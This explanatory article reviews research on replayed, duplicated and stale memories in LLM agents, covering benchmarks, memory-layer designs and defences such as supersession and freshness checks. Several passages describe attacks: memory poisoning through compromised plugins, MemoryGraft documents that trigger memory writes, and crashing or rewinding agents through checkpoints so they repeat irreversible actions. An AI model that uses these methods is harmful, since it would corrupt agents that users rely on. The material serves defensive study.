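# Replayed and duplicated memories in AI agents: attacks, deduplication and freshness checks

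## How agents store memories, and what a replay is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search, edit files, send messages or run code. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so developers give agents a long-term memory outside the model. Each item in this memory is a memory record, which may be a fact about a user, a rule, a decision, a summary of earlier work or the result of a tool call. The memory store is the database or files that hold the records between sessions.

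Records often stay in an agent's memory store after they stop being true, for example when a person moves house, a customer cancels a booking or a company changes its rules. A replay happens when a genuine, unaltered old record is presented to the agent again at a time, in a task or in a situation where it no longer holds. The agent may then treat the record as current. Duplication is a related problem in which extra copies of one record, whether verbatim or reworded, can look like independent confirmations even though they add no evidence. Attackers can cause both problems, but so can a retry after a crash, a restored backup, or an agent that reads its own old notes.

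### From a conversation to an action

A software team might use an agent to manage its releases. In March the team lead tells the agent that one reviewer may approve a release. In June, after a release goes badly, the team changes the rule to require two reviewers. In September an engineer asks the agent to publish a version that only one colleague has approved. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested agents on much the same case, in which an old policy required only one reviewer and its replacement forbade what the old one had permitted.

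*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing with other agents, and forgetting or rolling back. Even in a simple system, the release rule goes through the first four.

To store a memory, an application sends the conversation to a memory layer such as Mem0, which sits between the application and the agent's model. A language model then usually picks out what is worth keeping and writes it as a short note. "Let's use Postgres for this project" becomes "Project decision: use Postgres", and the March conversation would leave something like "One reviewer may approve a release". Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which the stored notes sometimes made a claim sound more certain than the user had, so a rule that the team lead meant as provisional might be stored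 as settled.

The memory layer then stores the sentence with metadata, such as the date and the user it belongs to. It also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores it for search.

Systems differ in how they handle the June rule when it arrives. Since April 2026, Mem0's automatic extraction has only added records, and its documentation states that "nothing is overwritten". If a user reports moving from Austin to Seattle, the store ends up with two records. Developers can still update or delete a record with an explicit call, or set an expiry date after which searches no longer return it. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a system that gives each fact a topic key. A newer fact with the same key supersedes the older one, so searches return the new version while the old one remains as history. Under either design, the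 March rule is still in the store in September.

The engineer's request becomes a search query. Most memory layers answer it by top-k retrieval, which returns the k records that score highest for the query, usually by similarity of meaning. Both release rules are about releases and reviewers, so both match the request about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested such ties using real facts that had changed over time, such as the team a cyclist rides for. Each question named the person or organisation concerned and asked for the current answer without hinting at it. Ranking by similarity alone put an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions. The dates were in the metadata, which a comparison of texts does not include. Some products rank by more than similarity. Mem0 now also weighs time when it orders results, though according to its *Platform* migration guide, it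 does not return these time signals as extra fields in the response.

The application determines which parts of a memory record the model reads. The sample code in Mem0's documentation requests three records and pastes their texts into the prompt as a list. LangChain's *How to add semantic search to your agent's memory* does the same with two. Both omit everything except the text, even though Mem0's search results include the dates on which each record was created and last updated. An application could pass those dates on, and extraction may write a date into the text itself, as in one of Mem0's examples about a user who moved "in January 2026". But neither is guaranteed, and Shen and colleagues call the text-only prompt the standard pattern. In their notation, a record has a text, a timestamp and a status flag, but only the text reaches the agent. The flag shows whether someone has revoked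 the record, that is, marked it as no longer valid while keeping it in the store.

So in September the model may read two lines, one allowing a single reviewer to approve a release and one requiring two reviewers, with nothing to show which came later. If k is small and other records take the remaining places, it may read only the old line. The model then publishes the version or declines to, and the outcome can also become a record, because Mem0 now stores an agent's own statements with the same weight as a user's.

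### Replay attacks on networks

Security engineers dealt with replay long before there were AI agents. Suppose a customer sends a bank an encrypted and signed order to pay someone 100 euros. An attacker on the network who can neither read nor alter the order can still record it and send it again. If the bank checks only that the signature is valid and the content is intact, it pays twice.

There are three common remedies. The bank can send the customer a nonce, a number used only once, and require the signed order to contain it. A replayed order contains an old nonce, so the bank rejects it. The bank can also require a timestamp and refuse any order older than, for example, two minutes. This requires clocks that agree, and an attacker can still replay the order within those two minutes. The third remedy is a sequence window, in which the sender numbers its messages and the receiver tracks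 a sliding range of recent numbers. The receiver rejects any message whose number is below the range or has already arrived. In each case, the signature or an equivalent check must cover the added number or time, or an attacker could replace it with a new one.

These ideas carry over to agent memory only in part. A payment order should take effect once, so a second arrival is always an error. A memory record is meant to be retrieved repeatedly, perhaps hundreds of times, so having seen it before is no reason for suspicion. Its age is also a poor guide to whether it is still valid. The one-reviewer rule held for about three months and then ended overnight, while another of the team's rules may hold for ten years. Validity depends on whether anything has since replaced the record. The record alone doesn't show this unless someone has marked it, so schemes that add signatures, logs or counters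 to agent memory must protect the state of the store as well as the single record.

### Authenticity and freshness

The bank mistakenly treated authenticity and freshness as the same property. Authenticity concerns who wrote a message or record and whether anyone has altered it since, while freshness concerns whether it still holds. A memory's authenticity depends largely on its provenance, the record of who or what wrote it, when, and from which source.

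*TRACE* (2026), a system for governing the memory of several cooperating agents, stores the two kinds of information as separate relations. One links a statement to its source, and the other links it to any later event that made it no longer apply. The paper's example is a booking confirmation, which remains authentic and traceable after the customer cancels. *MutMem* (2026), a design for cryptographically authorised changes to memory, makes a similar distinction. Cryptography can help to show that a record is still there and that only an authorised party changed it, but it cannot show that the record is true, because someone can correctly sign a false claim and a correct claim can become obsolete.

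The release rule passes every authenticity check because the team lead really said it, the memory layer recorded it faithfully, and nobody altered it afterwards. Shen and colleagues compare this case with six families of attack on agents' memories and document collections. All six bring in content that an attacker wrote, so a provenance check can detect its foreign origin. It can't detect a revoked policy this way, because the policy came from the organisation itself. They argue that the missing control is checking whether a record is still valid when it is retrieved. This is one form of freshness check, a test made before a record is used.

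Provenance can still help an agent establish freshness if the agent follows it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied what happens when the agent has access to the evidence. A memory derives from a source record, which a newer record later supersedes. The memory's link to its old source always remains correct, but the newer record makes the memory stale, meaning that it was valid when recorded and no longer is.

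In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents inherited six one-line memories and could look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory forbade reusing a discount. Where a newer record had lifted that ban, looking up the memory's source would also have brought up the newer record. Agents looked up that source in only about a fifth of the episodes in the main run, and where the ban had been lifted, 116 of 150 decisions followed the stale memory. When Nakayashiki used one of the two look-ups on the right source, decisions in line with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This shows that keeping the evidence intact is of little use if the agent checks other sources instead. However, the intervention relied on knowing which memory mattered, which a working agent does not know, and the scenario was constructed, so the results don't show how often such cases occur in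 practice.

Freshness also depends on the question. Lin and colleagues note that a historical audit may need a former policy that is unfit to guide today's task. If someone asks in September whether the April release followed the rules, the March record is the right one to use. Deleting every superseded record would prevent some replays, but it would also make that question unanswerable.

### Replay, duplication, staleness and poisoning

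A record can become stale without anything happening in the store. The one-reviewer rule became stale the day the team changed its policy in June, whether or not the agent read it again. If nobody told the agent about the change, the store contains only the old rule, with no sign of a conflict.

Replay happens when something presents a stale record as current, with or without an attacker. For example, a search in September may bring a rule from March into the prompt as if it were still in force, or a technician may restore a backup from May, and the agent goes back to using the old rule. In both cases, the content is genuine.

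Valid records can be duplicated too. Mem0 warns developers that storing the same content once as raw text and once through extraction can create two records. If an agent then finds both "One reviewer may approve a release" and "A single approval is enough to ship", it has only one piece of evidence, worded two ways.

Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious content in an agent's memory. For example, an attacker might get the agent to store the sentence "Releases by the platform team need no review", which was never the rule. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, an article for the trade publication IT Pro, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes the security analyst David Kasabji, who says this differs from an ordinary trick in a chat because the agent may act on the planted item weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. A pure replay, by contrast, adds no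 new content, so a filter that looks for lies or hidden commands won't detect it.

The categories can overlap. An attacker who saves the genuine March rule ten more times has both replayed and duplicated it, without misstating what the team once decided. If the copies are falsely dated September, the attack becomes poisoning. Poisoning can also involve many planted records that support one another.

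### What can cause a replay

The possible causes differ mainly in the access they require.

| Cause | Access needed | How the one-reviewer rule comes back |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker who can write to the store | Permission to write, directly or through a compromised component | The attacker saves the March rule again as a new record |
| An attacker who can only get a document read | None to the store; control over something the agent reads | A ticket links to the March handbook page, and the agent stores the rule again |
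| A faulty queue, cache or recovery process | No attacker; the component already handles the agent's data | A restored backup contains the March rule and lacks the June one |
| The agent itself | Its ordinary access to its own memory | The agent opens an old notes file at the start of a session |

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) lists three ways an attacker can get write access: a compromised plugin or tool with permission to write memories, a store that several users or agents share, and an insider with access to the database. The attack in that paper plants forged reasoning, so it is poisoning, but the same access would also allow a replay. The paper's attacker cannot read the agent's earlier writes, so they would need to get the old rule's text from elsewhere, such as an outdated handbook or an old email.

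An attacker with no access to the memory store has to work through the agent. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker prepares documents that contain code. When the agent reads these documents and runs the code, this triggers automatic writes to long-term memory. The attacker cannot alter existing records or intercept queries. Lin and colleagues sort six such attacks by the access they require, from writing into the agent's document collection to controlling only a web page that the agent happens to visit. All six plant the attacker's own content, so their success rates are evidence about poisoning and don't measure how often a genuine old document would have the same effect. A replay might be easier because an old handbook page contains no suspicious instructions, but it might also be harder because the attacker must find a real document whose outdated content happens to be useful.

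Software faults can cause replays without an attacker. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies the replay of old tool results, defines the threat as an adversary "or equivalently a faulty runtime component", such as a queue that delivers a result twice, a cache that returns a saved result in the wrong session, or a recovery process that hands it to another task. The paper cites two reported problems in real software. One was a production report of state leaking between conversation threads in LangGraph.js, a framework for building agents. The other was a flaw in a software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, that could send correct responses to the wrong client. Both problems concern data crossing from one context to another, not outdated rules.

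Recovery deserves particular suspicion because it is meant to bring back an earlier state. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state from which it can resume after a crash. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) takes up a concern from older work on rollback security that someone may illegitimately restore protected state to an "authentic but stale" version. *ACRFence* (2026) describes two kinds of attacker who could exploit checkpoint recovery. A malicious outside service can crash the agent just after an irreversible action, so that the framework restores a checkpoint and the agent acts again. An insider with permission to rewind the agent can do so deliberately. In the paper's example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the rewind, the agent has the token again but no memory of using it, and the insider directs it to delete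 another customer's data.

The classical remedies can fail when an agent resumes from a checkpoint. A payment service may recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the resumed agent can compose the payment again with a new number. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, explains that the outside service receives such retries as new requests, so the agent may send a payment twice. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back an agent's state, and the survey describes rollback as the least studied of the operations likely to reintroduce corruption.

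An agent can also replay its own records in normal use. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude models keep notes in files, and it automatically adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. The recommended directory listing shows each file's path and size but no date, and the recommended view of a file shows its text with line numbers. Claude can edit or delete outdated notes, and Anthropic suggests a prompt that reminds it to keep them current. Anthropic also advises developers to delete files that haven't been read for a long time. A file with the one-reviewer rule would not be deleted under that advice if the agent opened it before every release.

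## Why a model may use the old version when it also sees the new one

When a memory store keeps old versions of a fact, an ordinary search often brings both the old and the new version into the prompt, even without an attacker or a software fault. In experiments, models often answer with the old version, especially if the prompt gives no dates.

### Why the search returns both

A question about the current value matches every stored version about equally well, as with the two release rules. That is why similarity ranking often put an outdated version first in StaleBench. Murshed also measured which other versions the search returned and how models answered from them.

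The facts in the StaleBench benchmark come from TempLAMA, a dataset based on Wikidata that gives the years in which each fact held, from 2010 to 2020. StaleBench keeps 892 facts that had exactly one value in any given year and changed at least once, such as a person's employer or a country's head of government. Murshed used 424 of them to tune the search methods and the other 468 for testing. Each value becomes a short sentence in the store. The correct answer is Wikidata's value for the final year, so it doesn't depend on any system under test.

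The benchmark's current@1 measure is the share of questions for which the top search result gives the current value. Its contamination@5 measure is the share for which the top five results include both a current and a stale version of the fact. Ranking by similarity alone scored 0.464 on current@1 and 0.974 on contamination@5. Each fact had 2.1 different values on average, so picking a version at random would also have been right a little under half the time.

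A search can favour an older record because of how it is worded. *MoM* (2026), which proposes a memory that keeps one current value per fact, gives the example of a runner who asks an assistant for their best time over five kilometres. An early message stated the time plainly as 27:12. A later message mentioned the newer time only in passing, in the phrase "beat my PB of 25:50". According to *MoM*, the plain statement matches the question better, so the search returns the old time.

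Contamination is also common with personal facts. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested a store of facts such as the time of a regular meeting. When the store did not link revisions of the same fact, 70.3% of prompts contained a superseded value, usually beside the current one. They had revised 80% of the facts, so contamination would probably be less common in a typical store. They also note that scoring only the final answer hides the problem, because a model may happen to pick the right value from a contaminated prompt.

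### How models answer when they see both

Sorting by date can put the newer record first, but it doesn't remove the old one from the results. Murshed took the two records most similar to each question and moved the newer one to the top, which raised current@1 from 0.464 to 0.925. Contamination@5 stayed at 0.974 because the top five still contained the same records.

Murshed then gave the five records, without their dates, to two language models and asked them the same questions. Sorting by date lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 0.558 to 0.329 and raised GLM-4.6's only from 0.611 to 0.677. With no records, the models scored 0.088 and 0.244, so neither could have answered many of the questions from its own knowledge.

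Murshed also tested the effect of lower-ranked records, using two stores whose first results matched on all 468 questions. One kept all versions of each fact, and the other overwrote the old version when a new one arrived. Qwen2.5 scored 0.327 with the first store and 0.983 with the second, and GLM-4.6 scored 0.684 and 0.979. Only the records in places two to five differed, so they must account for the gap. A system could therefore look perfect when judged only by its first result, even if a model that also read the other results got about two thirds of the answers wrong.

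Overwriting also leaves room for records about other facts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stale record. Murshed therefore wrote prompts containing only the versions of interest and tested them with and without the year on each record.

| Records in the prompt, in order | Qwen2.5-14B, no years | Qwen2.5-14B, with years | GLM-4.6, no years | GLM-4.6, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
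| Current only | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Current, then stale | 0.314 | 0.925 | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| Stale, then current | 0.850 | 0.970 | 0.637 | 0.972 |
| Stale only | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the records had no years, Qwen2.5 largely repeated whichever version came last, which explains why sorting by date backfired. Applications commonly list the best result first, so sorting moved the current version to the top and left the stale ones closer to the question. When Murshed reversed the list, Qwen2.5's accuracy with date-sorted results rose from 0.329 to 0.703. With the store that overwrote old versions, reversing the list changed no answers. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, but one stale record still lowered its accuracy by at least 35 percentage points. The harm from the stale record is therefore the more general finding, and the strong effect of order may be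 particular to Qwen2.5.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026), a paper on managing the life cycle of memories, reports a similar gap. The pass rate was 75.8% on questions where the retrieved records contained no harmful stale information and 6.0% on questions where they were contaminated with it. If π is the share of contaminated questions, the overall pass rate is (1 − π) × 0.758 + π × 0.060. Cutting π from 27% to 8% should add about 13 points, and the paper reports a 12-point gap between two systems with those contamination rates. The two pass rates come from different questions, though, and the contaminated ones may have been harder for other reasons. Murshed's comparison is stronger evidence about the cause because it uses the same questions.

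### Dates help if they are right

Adding the year to each record almost removed the problem. With Qwen2.5, the two stores that had differed by 65.6 points both scored 0.983, and the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 1.5 points. Qwen2.5 did slightly worse with years when the prompt contained only the current version. An application that already has reliable dates can gain a lot by including them in the prompt. The sample code from Mem0 and LangChain does not include them.

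A model that relies on dates will also rely on incorrect ones. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to choose a meeting room. The prompt included a dated calendar entry with the correct room and an old note with a different one. When the note looked plainly old, the three larger models ignored it and the smallest followed it 19% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look increasingly current. In the most misleading version, the largest model followed the note every time and the smallest followed it 63% of the time.

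The models relied on the note much more once its date was just one day later than the calendar's, and later dates added little more. A separate check confirmed that the larger models could read the dates correctly, so misreading was not the cause. Restoring the note's "notes" label removed the increase. The effect matters for replay because an old record that an agent saves again may receive a new date. It also means that a model's good performance with accurate dates is a poor predictor of its performance with misleading ones.

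Hu and Ramachandran also found that the effect of order varied by model. Putting the old note first made the smallest model more likely to follow it and the two largest models less likely. Arranging the prompt to suit one model may therefore make another perform worse.

### Old facts and familiar facts

Models might also choose an old value because they had already learned it. A tightly controlled experiment in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) leaves this possibility open. Its questions came from MemoryAgentBench, a test of agent memory that provides numbered statements, some of which contradict earlier ones. The prompt explained that the statement with the higher number always takes precedence.

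For each of 74 questions, the researchers prepared two prompts with four statements each. The first contained the latest version of a fact and three unrelated statements. In the second, they replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version of the fact. This lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 wrong answers across the two models, the model gave the obsolete value. The two prompts were almost equally long, so the drop can't be due to extra text.

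But the updates in this benchmark are invented, and many contradict common knowledge. In one, the capital of France changes from Paris to Harare. When given no statements, Qwen2.5 answered none of the 74 questions about changed facts correctly, but it answered 19 of the 26 about unchanged facts correctly. When it was given the statements and answered "Paris", it may have been relying on its own knowledge as much as on the old statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separating the two explanations by using unfamiliar names or reversing the order of the statements.

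*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) found 67 MemoryAgentBench questions whose official answer is wrong because it depends on a statement that a later one replaced. For instance, one statement gives New Delhi as the capital of India and a later one gives Grosseto, but the answer key still uses New Delhi. The 74 questions in the swap experiment don't seem to have this fault, since both models got all of them right when they saw only the latest version.

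Familiarity can't fully explain why models use old values. In Murshed's test, reversing the same two statements changed Qwen2.5's accuracy by 53.6 points, although the facts were equally familiar in either order. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) avoided the familiarity problem by using arbitrary values. Its prompts assigned a value to each of 46 categories and then kept changing it, for example from "visual art: impressionism" to "visual art: baroque". The model had to give the latest value for each.

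Average accuracy across 39 models fell from 94% when each category had received three values to 3% when it had received 300. More than half of the errors were earlier values from the right category, and only 0.2% were values that appeared nowhere in the prompt. An earlier study of the same kind, *Unable to Forget* (2025), found that wrong answers at first came mostly from just before the final value, then from further back as updates accumulated. The newest value always comes last in these streams, which was the favourable order for Qwen2.5 in Murshed's test, but models evidently still make these errors when the history is long.

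Models differed widely in the experiment by Chattaraj and Raj. Claude 4.5 Opus recalled the latest value nearly as well as the first. OpenAI's o1 scored best at recalling first values but came 35th for latest values. Larger models were not reliably better at recalling the latest value. Top-k retrieval with a small k would never return 300 versions of one fact, so the extreme results apply mainly to agents that read an entire log or a long notes file.

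Even in ordinary retrieval, adding more statements can lower accuracy. Poikarayil and colleagues limited the statements a search could add to 64 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words), then raised the limit in steps to 512. Qwen2.5's accuracy over 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%. The latest statement was present every time, and so was the obsolete one wherever the fact had changed. The additional statements made it harder for the model to use a correction it already had. In a longer history, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Raising k is therefore a poor remedy when the current record is already among the results.

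### When the new record doesn't mention the old one

The conflicts so far have been explicit, with two different values for the same thing. In conversation, people often reveal a change without stating it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, asks for help recovering from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should no longer assume that the user commutes by bike.

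The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios and hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They tested each scenario in three ways:

- **Noticing an outdated belief.** A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- **Resisting a false premise.** A request takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
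- **Adapting behaviour.** An ordinary request, such as one for this week's commuting plan, mentions neither the bike nor the injury. The answer should still take the injury into account.

In some scenarios, both messages are about the same thing, such as where the user lives. In others, a change in one thing affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers for the first kind of scenario, then the second.

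| System | Noticing | Resisting a false premise | Adapting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42.0 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
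| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

The models without a memory system read the conversation history directly, though GPT-4o-mini needed a shortened version that kept both relevant conversations. They did worst on requests with a false premise. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the simpler changes when asked directly, but it rejected the outdated premise in only 30% of those scenarios. Users often put assumptions into their requests. An engineer might tell the release agent, "We have our one approval, so please publish", which assumes the old rule still applies. An agent that can state the new rule when asked may still fail to apply it here.

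LightMem is a memory system that stores and retrieves parts of the conversation. For requests with a false premise, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the model still failed in 99% of the cases where that evidence was available. Part of the problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored the new evidence. It found the related old record 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of these old records as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

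Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision when it stores memories. When a new conversation arrives, a language model examines the old records that the conversation might affect, including those on related subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. When CUPMem later answers a question, it treats only the active records as current facts. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better noticing and better resistance to false premises. Adapting behaviour remained difficult, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on that test without any memory system.

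The benchmark has some weaknesses. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, so newer ones may do better. The same team designed the benchmark and the prototype, CUPMem, although it chose CUPMem's categories independently of the benchmark's and fixed them before the evaluation. Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in their boot during a dry heatwave, and the model is expected to conclude that they no longer live there. The user could also be on a trip, so a few of the failures may reflect reasonable caution.

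*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found a similar gap in cases where a user's memories conflict and no single answer is right. Models were better at recognising and describing the conflict than at acting on it, for instance by asking the user a question that could resolve it.

### Showing history beside the current value

A model may use the old value even when the application tells it explicitly that a new one has replaced it. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested this with a small Qwen model and 130 changes taken from software fixes. The model answered questions about the current value after seeing either that value alone or a prompt of the form "was A; is now B". With the history included, accuracy fell from 0.954 to 0.846, and the share of answers that contained the old value but not the new one rose from 0.008 to 0.146.

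That is about 14 more wrong answers out of 130, even though the sentence stated which value was current. The evidence is limited because Yadav ran the test once with one answering model and used a smaller model from the same family to judge the answers.

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) compared ways of storing the history of invented users. On questions about past values, writing the earlier value into the current record as ordinary prose gave 79 correct answers out of 81. Keeping each version as a separate link in a bi-temporal graph, which records both when a fact held in the world and when the system stored it, gave 72. Spencer attributes the difference to the graph putting the superseded values back in front of the model as separate items.

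Yadav compared history with no history on questions about the present, while Spencer's 81 answers were to questions about the past, where a model needs the old value. Spencer also asked about current values, and a system that kept earlier values in prose gave 42 correct answers out of 42. But these came from only 14 questions, each asked three times, the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them, and there was no comparison without history. The memory systems also differed in more than how they presented old values. The two experiments therefore don't show that history is harmless in questions about the present, or that it would confuse every model.

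Together, the results support choosing which records to show the model based on the question. Yadav recommends keeping both current and historical records, with a separate way to read each. That would suit the release agent, which needs the old rule only for questions about the past. The application must recognise whether a question is about the present or the past, and neither study tested how reliably it could do so.

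## How an old statement becomes current again when it is stored again

When a new version of a statement arrives, a memory layer can retire the old one, so that searches for the current value no longer return it and the model doesn't have to choose between the two. This works well as long as each change brings a value the store has never held. But if the agent stores the old statement again, the memory layer may treat the repetition as another change and retire the correct version.

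### How MemStrata retires a value

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a memory layer designed mainly for coding assistants. Where possible, a language model splits each incoming statement into a subject, a relation and an object. If a statement says that a session timeout is 1800 seconds, the subject is the timeout setting, the relation is "is" and the object is "1800 seconds". The subject and relation together form the fact's key, and the object is its value.

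MemStrata then looks for an active record with the same key. What it does next depends on what it finds:

- **No active record.** It stores the statement as a new fact.
- **An active record with the same value.** It counts the statement as a repetition and reinforces the existing record.
- **An active record with a different value.** It closes the old record's validity interval, the period for which the store treats a record as current. It also links the old record to its replacement and makes the new one active.

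For the release rule, the key would be something like "the number of reviewers a release needs", with the value "one" in March and "two" in June. Searches return only active records, so from June the agent finds only the two-reviewer rule, while the March record remains as history. This step uses no similarity score, and no language model judges whether the statements conflict. But a model extracts the key, so this step works only if both statements receive the same key.

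Yadav tested MemStrata on four small sets of software changes: 30 renamed functions, 20 changed settings, 20 new package versions and 20 changed interfaces. Each change was presented as two statements that differed only in the value, always with the older one first, so only their order showed which was current. MemStrata answered every question correctly in the first three sets and 95% in the fourth. Ordinary similarity search with the same answering model answered between 20% and 43% correctly.

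In many of the failures with ordinary search, the model refused to answer. When Yadav's prompt required an answer, the model gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary search and 0% to 3% with MemStrata. The 15% was for package versions, where guessing the higher number usually works. When Yadav switched off only supersession, MemStrata's average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as ordinary search, which is good evidence that retiring old values produced the gain. On facts that had not changed, MemStrata did no better than ordinary search.

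The sentences in these tests followed simple templates. In another test with freer prose, the extraction step worked reliably on only about 44% of the changes. MemStrata scored 62% on that test, below the 74% for a search whose results a language model had reordered.

A follow-up paper, *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026), took its changes from 707 real problem reports and their fixes on GitHub. A language model looked for fixes that changed a single value, and Yadav kept a change only if MemStrata's own extractor gave the old and new statements the same key, which left 130 changes, or 18% of the fixes. When the model had to answer, it was right on 98.5% of them with MemStrata and 61.5% with ordinary search. Because of the selection, these scores measure how well supersession works once extraction has succeeded, not how well it would handle the other 577 fixes.

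During this work, Yadav found that MemStrata ignored capitalization and punctuation when it compared values. It therefore treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repetition, reinforced the old record and lost the change. Yadav corrected the comparison.

### One sequence, two histories

The team lead states the one-reviewer rule in March and the two-reviewer rule in June. In September, the agent stores the March statement again. Because it differs from the active value, MemStrata's rule closes the June statement and makes the March statement current.

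Whether this is right depends on what happened outside the store. The agent may have opened the March handbook page while preparing a release and stored what it found there. That would be a re-read, in which the agent reads an old value again from an old source, and the team would still require two reviewers. Or the team may have gone back to one reviewer because waiting for a second took too long. That would be a revert, a real change back to an earlier value.

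In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav proves that a memory layer with limited information can't tell these cases apart. The proof concerns the resolver, the part of the memory layer that decides which value is current. It assumes that the resolver receives only each statement's key, its value and its place in the order. If k is the key and t₁ < t₂ < t₃ are the times at which the statements arrive, both histories give the resolver the same input:

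(k, A, t₁), (k, B, t₂), (k, A, t₃)

The correct answer is B after a re-read but A after a revert. A deterministic resolver that gets the same input in both histories returns the same answer, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Guessing doesn't avoid the problem. In *Old Is Not False*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for systems that remember video frames, and their proof also covers rules that choose at random. A rule's probabilities of being right in the two histories add up to at most 1. A resolver that tosses a coin is right half the time in each, and one that is right more than half the time in one history must be right less than half the time in the other.

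The proof doesn't apply to a resolver that has more information. A team lead would probably say "we're going back to one reviewer", and a handbook page may have a date. But a memory layer can lose these clues before it compares the values. MemStrata's extraction prompt specifies a short subject and relation, one value and no commentary, so the words "going back to" probably wouldn't affect the decision. According to Yadav, a resolver without such clues must get more evidence that a change occurred, follow a fixed policy that will sometimes be wrong, or decline to answer.

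### What happened when 130 old statements returned

Yadav used the same 130 software changes to measure the effect of a re-read. MemStrata received all the old statements, then all the new ones, and then all the old ones again, word for word. The new values remained the correct answers, but MemStrata's score fell from about 128 out of 130 to 14.

| Method | Correct before the re-read | Correct after it | Gave the old value after it |
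|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 61.5% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Search results sorted by time of storage | 50.8% | 6.9% | 73.9% |
| MemStrata | 98.5% | 10.8% | 88.5% |
| MemStrata with a guard | – | 97.7% | 0.8% |

After the re-read, MemStrata did far worse than simple similarity search, which it had beaten before. Similarity search keeps every version, so the model could still find the new value and chose it about half the time. MemStrata had retired the new value, so the model usually saw only the old one. Sorting by time of storage also failed, but it had already done poorly before the re-read. Recent statements about other subjects often took up the space in the prompt, and the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions.

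The guard in the last row is an optional rule against bringing back retired values. When a statement arrives, MemStrata checks whether it has already retired that value for the same key. If so, it leaves the active value in place. When A returns in September, the guard keeps B because A has already been retired.

The fall to 10.8% is convincing because it follows directly from MemStrata's rule, and because Yadav, who develops the system and declares a commercial interest in it, has little reason to exaggerate such a failure. The guard's success is weaker evidence. Yadav tested the guard after seeing the failure and on the same 130 cases. In all of them, the returning value came from a re-read, so a rule that rejects all returning values was almost certain to succeed. The result shows that the guard works as designed, but not that the policy suits real projects.

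This test has the same limits as Yadav's earlier one, which put a fact's history in the prompt. Yadav also supplied the old statements deliberately, so the test doesn't measure how often working agents store old material again.

### What the guard costs

After a real revert, the guard keeps the wrong value. If the team returns to one reviewer in October, the agent will still require two. Yadav didn't measure this problem, but it follows from the rule just as the failure without the guard does.

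The drawback is most serious for facts that can take only two values. Suppose a memory record says that a feature is switched on, and the team then switches it off. MemStrata retires "on" and makes "off" active. From then on, the guard rejects every statement that the feature is on, even after the team switches it back on, so the stored value can change only once.

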